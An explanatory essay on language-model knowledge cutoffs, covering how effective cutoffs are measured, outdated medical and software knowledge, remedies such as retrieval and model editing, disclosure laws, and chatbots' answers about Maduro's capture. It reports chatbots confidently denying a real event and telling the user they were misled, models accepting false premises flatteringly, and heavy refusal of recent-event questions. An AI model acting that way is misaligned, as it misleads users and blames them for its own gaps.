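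Grok 4 is the clearest case. It averaged 1.67 out of 2 until November 2024, when its scores fell in two quick steps and the share of questions it refused rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. The cutoff date xAI gives for the model agrees with this result.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell moderately in February 2023 and almost to zero in December 2024. The later drop is close to the developer's date in the table, although Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gave March 2025 for the same model. GPT-OSS-120B has three different dates. OpenAI may have included some text from 2024, but the model's answers about the news were already much worse from September 2023.

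### Missing data or trained refusal?

A lower score does not prove that the training text lacked the event. Developers can train an assistant to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and it may then refuse questions about events that the text covered. Pęzik and colleagues report refusals for this reason. The last column below shows each average score divided by the share of questions that the model tried to answer, assuming that a refusal scored 0.

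| Model and period | Average score | Refused | Score per attempted question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | About 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

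Claude Sonnet 4's answers about events after February 2023 were just as good as its answers about earlier events. Its score fell only because it answered fewer questions about the later ones. This could be because Anthropic made the model more cautious about recent events, or because the model was trained on less text about them and could detect which answers it lacked. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by making the model choose an answer every time, or by testing the base model before any refusal training.

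Missing data is the better explanation for GPT-OSS-120B, which still tried to answer about two thirds of the later questions but gave much worse answers. Mistral Small 3.2 also showed both refusal and ignorance. It attempted only 15 questions about events in 2025 and got all of them wrong.

The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4's first break could mark the end of an initial round of pre-training, followed by more selective updates. This is less convincing given their full results, in which 13 of the 35 models tested, from nine developers, have a break between 12 and 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished collecting data in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or something may have changed in the web text that all the companies collect. Harder questions can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4 and GPT-4o have no such break.

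Changepoint detection can also make a gradual decline look abrupt. It represents every series as a set of flat stretches, so a steady two-year decline in a model's knowledge will still appear as one or two sudden drops.

### Why knowledge fades before the cutoff

Developers should expect a gradual decline even if they collect text evenly up to the last day, because people go on writing about an event for years. Suppose every event leads to 100 web pages in its first month and 10 each month after, and a model's training text ends in December 2025. An event from December 2022 will have 460 pages by then, while an event from the final month will have at most 100, so the model will have less than a quarter as much text about the newer event.

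Repeated crawling increases the difference. A page from 2022 has had dozens of chances to enter a developer's collection, while a page from the last week may have had none. Removing duplicates reduces this advantage but, as RedPajama shows, does not eliminate it.

Two models can therefore differ in their knowledge of an event that happened before both of their cutoffs. A model trained on text up to the end of 2026 will probably answer questions about December 2025 better than one whose text stopped that month, because its training data includes another year of writing about the same events. For the same reason, there is no single correct effective cutoff, so a researcher has to decide how far a model's accuracy may fall before its knowledge counts as having ended.

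### Why a model's own answer is unreliable

The easiest test, asking the model for its cutoff, is unreliable because the model has no record of its own training. Its developer writes the documentation after collecting the training text, so that text cannot contain it. The text contains many statements about earlier models, including the version of GPT-3.5 whose cutoff was September 2021. This probably explains why GPT-OSS-120B and other models gave that date as their own cutoff.

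Answers copied from another model in post-training can also add mistakes, a risk Ai2 guarded against with Olmo 3. The year a model gives as the current one also comes from fine-tuning, as van Adrichem and colleagues found in Olmo 2.

Models that misstate their cutoff mostly give a date that is too early. In the tests by Pęzik and colleagues, no model gave a later date than its developer did, and several gave dates more than two years too early. All four of Meta's Llama models gave the correct date, which suggests that Meta had supplied it in training or in the prompt. A correct answer is therefore a sign that someone supplied the date, which the user could also find in the documentation.

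### One person's estimates for 2026 models

The Lodz researchers published their results in late 2025, and the leading models have since changed. In August 2026 Shankar tested newer models with multiple-choice quizzes, based on facts from Wikipedia, about what happened on particular days. Each question had eight options, so a model that picks at random gets 12.5% right. Accuracy declines gradually, so he took the midpoint of the decline as the effective cutoff. Multiple choice reduces refusals, since the model has to pick an answer.

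For several models, his estimates were close to the published dates. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Anthropic models became less accurate on events from around the end of December 2025, within a month or so of their reported cutoff of January 2026. He estimated a cutoff of late February 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. One model in that family, Luna, appeared to know about future events, but he attributes this to its high error rate throughout the quiz, which made the drop in accuracy hard to locate.

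Claude Opus 5 was the exception. Anthropic gives its cutoff as May 2026, yet Shankar found that it answered questions about recent events no better than the models with a January cutoff. He got the same result when he varied the questions and also asked about version numbers of programming packages.

Ordinary fading doesn't explain this well. It should affect the January models too, so a model with four more months of similar text should still have outperformed them. Perhaps Anthropic added only a little text from those months, or added it mainly in post-training. In either case, the May date would describe the data correctly but be a poor guide for a user asking about April.

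These are one person's estimates, and Shankar warns that some of his conclusions could be completely wrong because there is little public information to check them against. His inference that Anthropic's recent models share a single pre-training run is weaker than the quiz results because it assumes that a base model is finished at about the time its training text ends.

### The dates that developers publish

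The table gives reported cutoffs for prominent models available in late 2026. The dates for the Claude 5 models come from Anthropic, and the date for GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The others come from Jozefiak's *How stale is your AI?* (2026), which links every model to a document from its developer.

| Model | Released | Reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | September to November 2026 | June 2026 |
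| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | 1 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | 9 July 2026 | 16 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | January 2025 |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | August 2024 |

The gap between cutoff and release ranges from about three months for Anthropic's September models to 13 months for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's row shows a model older than Gemini 4, so it doesn't reflect Google's newest training data. Jozefiak found a published cutoff for only 10 of the 20 models he checked in September. He could not establish one for DeepSeek V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, among others.

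Anthropic gives two dates for a model, the reliable knowledge cutoff and the end of the training data, which can be months apart. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025 and the training data runs to July 2025, so its answers about spring 2025 are likely to be patchy. The company's pages have not always agreed. The help page that gives July for Haiku 4.5 gives August 2025 as the end of Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data. A model catalogue by otterdays lists August 2025 as Sonnet 4.6's reliable date and January 2026 as the end of its training data.

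For its more recent models, Anthropic gives the same month for both dates, which is surprising given how knowledge fades. Shankar wonders whether a new post-training technique is the reason. Until someone outside the company tests these models in the same way, it would be sensible to treat their knowledge of the last few months before that date as less certain than the rest.

### What the law requires about dates

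The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The template has a field for the date on which the developer last acquired training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary must cover every stage from pre-training to post-training. For text collected by crawlers, developers must also give the period of collection, although the Commission allows some flexibility where the period is impractical to establish.

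These dates describe when developers collected data, not how current the model's knowledge is. The template has no field for an effective cutoff or for how the text is distributed across years. A developer of a model like RedPajama could truthfully enter a date in 2023, and a reader couldn't tell that the model best predicted Wikipedia as it stood in 2019.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how far the dates for one model can diverge. OpenAI's crawler collected text from about March 2013 to May 2026, but the summary lists 6 August 2026 as the date of the latest data, and the company's documentation gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April. These dates could all be correct if the newest data consists of example tasks, synthetic text or users' conversations and contains little news. The same explanation would fit the mismatch in Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic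 has not confirmed it.

The wording can make even the collection date uncertain. OpenAI writes that it collected "some data" no later than 6 August, which, read literally, leaves open whether it collected other data after that. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, criticises similar wording from Anthropic in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It argues that such phrases sound informative but commit the company to little.

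Developers must publish the summary by the time they put a model on the EU market. If they train the model further on new data, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

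California also has a training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires dates among other details. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* finds that Anthropic's filing misses the spirit of the law, but counts dataset dates among the law's less important requirements. That may be right for a copyright holder checking whether a company used a particular book, but a user checking whether an answer is out of date needs the dates more than almost anything else in the filing. Test results showing how accuracy changes from month to month would help that user most.

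## Facts that change after the cutoff: the medical guideline test

A model may answer "I don't know" when asked about an event it has never read about, but if a fact it learned has since changed, it can give the outdated answer. In a 2026 study described below, Guan, Jin and colleagues give the example of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, which has revised its treatment advice as new drugs became available. A model trained mostly on the 2018 version of the guideline could repeat advice that no longer applies, and the wording would look just like that of a correct answer.

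### One guideline, two versions

In 2025, *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reported a test using COVID-19 treatment guidelines. The researchers compared the 25 August 2021 and 26 June 2023 versions of a guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America and picked out the recommendations that differed. They automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about the changes. Several GPT and Llama models then answered the same questions, with identical prompts and randomness turned off.

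GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, whose training text probably runs past June 2023, all scored over 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, which have earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The researchers conclude that newer data, not just more parameters, produced the improvement. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), an expanded version of the study, warns that people may trust a fluent answer too much, especially when they are under stress.

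The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't really establish it. Every model with newer data was also newer and generally better, and LLaMA-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B. Questions about recommendations that had stayed the same would have helped show whether general ability explained part of the gap, since the older models would then have done worse on those too. The cutoffs are also only presumed. The guideline went from version 5 to version 11 between the two dates, so many of the changes were probably public well before June 2023.

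COVID-19 is also an unusually easy case, because people wrote so much about it. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested a much wider range of medicine. They collected successive versions of guidelines from a public database and had language models find the differences and write 721 questions. Each question names the year of the newer guideline and offers its advice, the older advice, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of responses of each kind, leaving out invalid ones:

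| Model | Current advice | Superseded advice | Other wrong answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1 | 16.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 25.3 | 14.0 | 5.6 |

Most of GPT-5's mistakes were superseded advice, which it chose about five times as often as the two other wrong answers combined.

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the models' cutoffs. This is more like the way knowledge fades before a cutoff than the sudden improvement in the COVID-19 study. The models were also poor at matching advice to the right year. When Guan and colleagues asked about the same pair of recommendations for every year from 2000 to 2026, GPT-5 switched from the old one to the new one at the right point in only about 4% of cases.

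### Lead limits and software libraries

Pęzik and colleagues found a similar error when they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it indirectly whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied higher, less protective thresholds from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, without mentioning that they might be out of date. The European Union had set its limit at 15 in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff. The researchers call the OSHA standards outdated, but the European limit did not replace them, so the model's answer might have been legally correct for a factory in Ohio. It was still risky because it did not warn the user that regulators elsewhere had since set a stricter limit.

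Software gives cleaner measurements, since a program either runs or doesn't. *RustEvo^2* (2025) covers changes to libraries (collections of reusable functions) in the programming language Rust. Without documentation, five models solved 56.1% of tasks based on changes from before their cutoffs and 32.5% of tasks based on later changes. The later tasks may have been harder, but *LibEvoBench* (2026) found that most recent models from several developers became less accurate on newer versions of Python libraries where functions had changed, while their accuracy on unchanged functions hardly moved.

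### Telling old answers from invented ones

An outdated answer and an invented one are both wrong, but they have different causes. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated them by using Wikidata's dated records of who held which position. They asked 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and compared each wrong answer with the full list of past holders. The table shows three kinds of error about facts that changed after the cutoff, with examples and counts from Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff they put at September 2022:

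| Kind of error | Question | Model's answer | Correct answer | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stale recall: the person had left before the cutoff | Who coaches PSG in 2026? | Tuchel | Luis Enrique | 190 |
| Obsolete: the person held the post at the cutoff | Who governs Pennsylvania in 2024? | Wolf | Shapiro | 165 |
| Invention: no record of the person in the post | Who coaches NK Lokomotiva in 2026? | Bilić | Jelavić | 864 |

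Only the Pennsylvania error comes purely from the cutoff. Tuchel had already left Paris when the training text ended, so that error seems more likely to come from old pages outnumbering newer ones, as in the Wikipedia experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In all six models tested, invented answers outnumbered the other two kinds of error combined, although a gap in Wikidata could make a real former coach look invented.

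The researchers then trained linear probes, like those Laubrock used, to predict whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a changed fact gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.93 on facts they had not been trained on. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of truthfulness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. A second probe, trained to distinguish outdated answers the model had recalled from answers it had made up, scored 0.89 or higher on every model.

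Confidence checks fail because a model can give an outdated answer with high confidence. Almost a third of the outdated answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer, measured by how concentrated the probabilities were.

A network can't contain an event that happened after its training, so the probe must be using something that predicts change. It has more to go on than how often a position changes hands, since a formula based only on that history scored 0.709, against 0.905 for the probe on the same questions. The probe also did better on facts that a large collection of training text often mentioned together with dates. The model may therefore represent how old its evidence is, though the experiment doesn't show this directly.

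Such a signal could help decide which answers to look up. When only 20% of questions could be checked, the probe caught 63% of outdated answers, compared with 49% for the history formula and 45% for a measure of uncertainty. But using the probe requires access to the network's internal numbers, which users of commercial models don't have. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and the answers were single names. Nobody has shown that the method works for drug doses or tax rules.

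### Answer keys also go out of date

Developers find factual errors by comparing a model's answers with a benchmark's answer key, which can be older than the model. The key for the SelfAware benchmark, released in 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular benchmarks against current information from the web. Among questions whose answers can change, the share with an outdated answer key ranged from 24% for Natural Questions to 64% for BoolQ. GPT-4o-mini lost points for up-to-date answers on 17% to 24% of these questions, depending on the benchmark, and Llama 2 7B did so on 9% to 15%.

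These percentages don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole, because most of their questions may have fixed answers. In a manual check, the automatic search for current facts was right only about 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini extracted the "current" answers from the search results, which may have inflated its own agreement with them. Even so, an outdated answer key favours the model with older knowledge, and a developer who used the same key as a reward in reinforcement learning would train the old answer back in.

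### Retraining from scratch

The most thorough remedy is to train a new model on newly collected text. This updates millions of facts and the connections between them, and nobody has to list what changed. It is also the most expensive remedy, because the developer has to repeat pre-training, post-training and safety testing. Old pages in the new crawl can still leave the model with old facts, as with RedPajama.

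### Continued pre-training

Another option is to train the old model further on recent text, which takes less compute than training a new one. The main danger is forgetting, because gradient descent changes the weights to fit the new text without protecting what they stored before.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, studied this on 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot, then updated it on each of the others in turn. The best general remedy for forgetting was replay, which means mixing old text into each update. In the version below, half of each month's tokens came from the new snapshot and half from earlier ones, and the learning rate fell over the years. The table gives the loss compared with a single model trained at the end on all the months, so lower is better:

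| Method | Total training tokens | Loss on earlier months | Loss on the latest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 440 billion | +0.082 | −0.011 |
| Updates with half old text | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

Without replay, perplexity on older text was about 9% higher. With replay, the updated model did nearly as well as the retrained models on old text and better than them on text from the latest month, by which time the most recent retrained model could be almost two years old. The updated model also used 2.6 times less computation.

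However, that saving adds up over seven rounds of retraining. The last retrained model used only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the updated one. Continued training therefore greatly helps a developer who needs a current model every month, but not one who is starting from nothing and needs a single model.

There is also no single amount of old text that works best for every subject. Replay improved predictions about mathematics and NumPy, a Python library whose earliest form dates from 1995. It worsened predictions about PyTorch, released in 2016, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Some forgetting is useful, since a model that retains everything equally well also retains superseded instructions.

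Li and colleagues didn't find a method that beat retraining on every test. They mostly measured the perplexity of small base models, and they did not post-train the updated models. A company would have to repeat post-training and testing after each update, which could cost more than the extra pre-training. Fine-tuning an existing assistant on a list of new facts would avoid some of this work, but Gekhman and colleagues found that it can damage old knowledge.

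### Editing single facts

If only a few facts have changed, a developer can try to alter them directly in the weights. A well-known method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats one layer of the network as a store of facts. A matrix W turns a vector k, which represents a subject such as a company, into a vector that carries information about it. To make the layer return a new vector v instead, the simplest update is

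W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The edit hardly affects subjects whose vectors are very different from k. ROME refines this formula to protect other facts better. An edit takes little computation and no new training text, but somebody has to know which fact changed.

Changing one fact usually changes others. Suppose Maria Lopez becomes head of an invented company, Acme. The RippleEdits benchmark tests whether an edited model also gets the consequences right. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for two recent methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects, and *PropMEND* (2025) defines the kinds of question. The examples here are invented:

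| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the subject | Who runs Acme Inc.? | 100% | 100% |
| A fact about the new answer | Where was the head of Acme born? | 48% | 50% |
| A logical by-product | Which company does Maria Lopez run? | 21% | 26% |
| A different starting point | Who runs the maker of Acme Cola? | 0% | 0% |

This is because the formula changes what the layer returns for "Acme" but leaves the entry for "Maria Lopez" alone. Two-step questions have a further problem, which *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) calls "hopping too late". The network may identify Acme as the cola's maker only after the edited layer, and then retrieve the old head of the company from a later one. Putting the same edit into several layers raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 percentage points,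 but to only about 32%.

Newer methods do better, though partly on easier measures. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports a 9.4% relative improvement over the best earlier method on questions with two to four steps. Its test requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, and the editor has to supply the other changed facts in the chain.

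Editing also scales badly. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) applied large numbers of real changes from Wikidata and found that simple continued fine-tuning consistently beat the specialised editing methods, and that retrieval beat them by a wide margin. Editing therefore seems best suited to a few isolated corrections.

### Retrieval

Retrieval can supply a fact on the day it changes, and the user can check the source. Retrieval adds work to every question, because the software has to search and the model has to process more text. It is usually the best remedy for a single changed fact, but it has several weaknesses.

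Search results can be wrong, old or contradictory. In the study by Guan and colleagues, one set of medical search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines from 79.7% to 85.3%, and another lowered it to 76.6%. In one failure they examined, the software found the right guideline, but other web pages conflicted with it and the model answered wrongly. Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect with BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 7B's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the old answer key, but adding the passage shifted them towards the old answers.

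The model can also ignore or misuse a correct document. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of 270 changes to Python libraries, with full documentation. Only 66% of the programs that used the updated function ran. Asking the models to reason about the change or check their own code raised that figure by about 11 points. Of the programs that did not adopt the change, 16% used the old function. The models were fairly small or old, and the best current ones would probably do better.

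Retrieved facts don't fully replace background knowledge either. In the Rust experiment, models given the right documentation solved 71% of tasks about changes made before their cutoffs, but only 41% of tasks about later changes. *Are LLMs Prescient?* tested models on predicting the outcomes of news events and found that their predictions got worse as their training text aged, even with retrieval. A model that has missed two years of news may lack the background to choose a search or interpret the results. Retrieval also doesn't help if the model doesn't search or if it rejects what it finds, and recent models have done both.

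For some facts, developers don't have to rely on the model's judgment. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents, which are models that write and run software on their own. Whenever the agent tries to add a library, the tool looks up the latest version in the official registry. If the agent has chosen an older version, the tool blocks the change and reports the latest one. This works because a registry gives one answer that a program can check. Medicine has no equivalent, since several medical societies may publish different advice about the same disease.

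## A news event after the cutoff: the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On Saturday 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Shortly before 9 am Eastern Time, hours after the raid, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini why the United States had done this. It used the free default versions because most people use those. It also asked Perplexity, a language-model search service that advertises "real-time answers to any question".

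*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, a post on the technology news site Slashdot, quotes the worst answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. It suggested that the user had mixed up real events, perhaps because of sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Perplexity replied that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting" and that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025". Gemini answered correctly. Claude at first had no information about the event, then searched the web and corrected itself.

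The raid had taken place that morning, so no model's training text could have covered it. Two of the four products found information about it by searching, and the other two gave answers that wrongly denied it had happened.

### How a gap became a denial

The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, so it had been trained on many texts in which Maduro governed Venezuela and none in which US forces had captured him. Wired asked about the capture as an established fact, which contradicted what the model had learned.

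A search would have resolved the contradiction, but chatbots don't search for every question because searching takes time and computing power. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, explains that an automated routing system decides whether to search based on signals from the prompt and its context. Companies do not disclose how these systems work.

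Wired's question was probably hard to route because it has almost the same wording as "Why did the US invade Panama and capture Manuel Noriega?" A model can answer that question well from its weights, since the invasion of Panama took place in 1989. Neither question contains a word such as "today" or "latest".

Suppose giving a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as running a search. If searching reliably fixes the answer, it is worthwhile whenever the model's answer without a search has more than a 2% chance of being wrong. But the system has to estimate that chance before it searches, and a model with no information about Maduro's capture will tend to underestimate it. Elbadry and colleagues found that models often give outdated answers with high confidence, so a system that uses the model's confidence to decide when to search will miss many of the questions that most need one.

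Without a search, ChatGPT had only the question and its weights. It could have said that it had no record of a capture, which would have been a true statement about its training text. It said instead that there had been no capture, which is a claim about the world. Whether the missing record supports that claim depends on when the event would have happened:

odds after = odds before × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

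Suppose that, before the model considers its own knowledge, there is a 50% chance that the user is describing a real event, and that the training text misses only 1% of events this large from the period it covers:

| When the event would have happened | Chance of no record if it happened | Chance of no record if it did not | Chance that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 1% | 100% | 1% |
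| After the cutoff | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Newspapers everywhere would have reported the capture of a president, so if a model's training text doesn't mention it, that is strong evidence that it didn't happen before the cutoff, but no evidence about whether it happened afterward. The mistake of ruling out a later event because the text doesn't mention it is especially easy to make with very important events, because a model could safely rule those out if they belonged to the period its text covers. To avoid it, the model has to take into account that time has passed since its training text ended, and some models fail to do so even when the prompt contains the proof.

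Once an answer begins with a denial, the model continues it as such texts usually continue, by explaining how the reader came to be misled. This probably accounts for the invented confusion about headlines. Google's Gemini had made a similar error half a year earlier. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. A Portuguese broadcaster got nearly the same reply. The cutoff explains this case less well, because the astronauts' stay began in June 2024 and the training text probably included some of the coverage.

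### Training against false premises

Developers have good reasons to teach a model to challenge its users. InstructGPT gave several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating, and a sycophantic model will agree with almost anything a user says. The obvious remedy is to train the model on questions with false premises and reward it for rejecting those premises.

This can teach a model to deny anything unfamiliar. People who write such questions usually invent the premise, and they can't write about events that haven't happened yet, so nearly every premise that the model doesn't recognise in training is false. If 980 out of 1,000 are false, a model that flatly denies them all will be right 98% of the time, and training will reward the habit. After release, users begin to ask about real events that happened after the training text was written. If these make up half of the unfamiliar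 premises, the same habit is right only half the time.

This is an inference from how the training works, and OpenAI's training data may have avoided the problem. A developer could avoid it by including true but unfamiliar premises and rewarding the model for saying that it has no record of them and needs to check.

Post-training strongly affects whether a model admits ignorance. Pęzik and colleagues found that the share of news questions a model declined after the date its knowledge dropped off ranged from 13% for Google's small Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they attribute the range to differences in post-training. But their prompt told the models to write "I don't know" when necessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the default model in the Gemini app that denied the astronauts' long stay, so a model that admits ignorance when told to may not do so for an ordinary user.

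Making models less suspicious of their users would create a different problem. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, took real news stories from February 2026 and changed one detail in each question. In one story, an organisation called the Center for Progressive Reform said that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in a conservative plan. The altered question attributed the figure to the Heritage Foundation. The chatbots could search, and each question had six options, including one for insufficient information. The table gives results for 100 questions per model:

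| Model | Answered correctly | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On unaltered questions, the same four models scored between 88% and 96%. The test is harsh, since a user who has forgotten which think tank produced a figure might reasonably be satisfied with "53%". Still, GPT-5, made by the same company as the chatbot that denied Maduro's capture, accepted 64% of the false premises. A system that judges premises by how likely they sound will make both errors, because the capture was true but sounded implausible, and the altered details were false but sounded plausible. Only checking premises against a good source will help with both.

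A model with search still may not check the premise. Suzgun and colleagues argue that models often accept the user's account and then look for material that fits it. Noticing a false premise is also not enough to answer correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed far more false premises than Grok 4 but chose the right option less often.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect?

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior", since a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, and warned readers that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center disagreed. On 5 January it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the failure was in deciding when to search. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose to search "based on what you ask". CJR argues that if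 a product advertised this way fails to search for a simple question about the news, that is a defect users should not have to anticipate.

Others also found that the answers changed quickly. Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Wired had asked for comment, reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT could answer the question a couple of hours later. He thinks OpenAI had patched this particular problem by hand. A reader who commented on Slashdot that afternoon also got current answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

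Any such patch was incomplete. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published by the Indian news site Republic World on 5 January, describes a conversation in which ChatGPT first treated news reports of the capture as speculation, then called the event fictitious and said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity all confirmed the capture. Republic World blames GPT-5.2's August 2025 cutoff, but Trump had been in office for seven months by then. The mistake about Trump fits a September 2024 cutoff much better, so the site may have named the wrong model.

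The Tow Center is more convincing about the cause. Fixed weights can't gain knowledge of an event between Saturday and Monday, so something outside them must have changed. But one successful query doesn't show what changed. OpenAI may have adjusted the routing, two days of headlines may have made the question look more like news, or the routing decision may vary from one attempt to the next.

Wired's description is fair about the missing knowledge, but it is a poor excuse for the denial, because a model that can't search can still say when its information ends. CJR similarly criticizes the tone, arguing that answers like Perplexity's could persuade people that someone has manipulated them. But CJR's article is too generous when it calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it mentions late 2025. The answer also states, without giving a date, that there had been no invasion resulting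 in Maduro's capture.

Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to the Tow Center, this led the system to use less computation on the question, so the answer could have relied on stale data. Outsiders can't check this explanation. If it is right, the system would use the least computation on the questions where old information is most likely to be wrong, because sudden, extraordinary news can look like a hoax.

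### Testing chatbots on the news

A single question on one morning can't show how common such errors are. The largest study by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, drawn from their audiences' searches, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each prompt asked the chatbot to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which chatbot had written them.

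They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always a factual error. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers, such as a link that did not support the claim next to it. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other three, almost entirely because of its sourcing. All four had similar rates of significant inaccuracies, from 18% to 22%.

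Outdated information was one of the most common errors. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by the time of the test. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer when asked who the pope was. Copilot did so even though it gave the date of his death in the same reply. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), including extra questions that some broadcasters added, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study.

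The broadcasters are not neutral, because they were judging how well the chatbots treated their own work and they want AI companies to give them more control over that work. The study also provides little evidence about the first hours after an event, because the organisers had to fix the questions well in advance. It does show that, weeks after the news had changed, the chatbots were still making the kind of mistake ChatGPT made about Maduro.

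In the main part of their study, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on much fresher news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they gave the chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, based on BBC stories published the same day. Four of the chatbots got more than 90% right, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. GPT-5 got 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

They also switched off web search for the English questions. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Guessing would give 20%, so the weights still helped, mostly because many questions concerned new developments in familiar stories. More than 70% of all errors occurred because the model found nothing relevant or found a source with different details. In only about 8% of errors, the model overrode what it found with its own reasoning or what it had learned in training.

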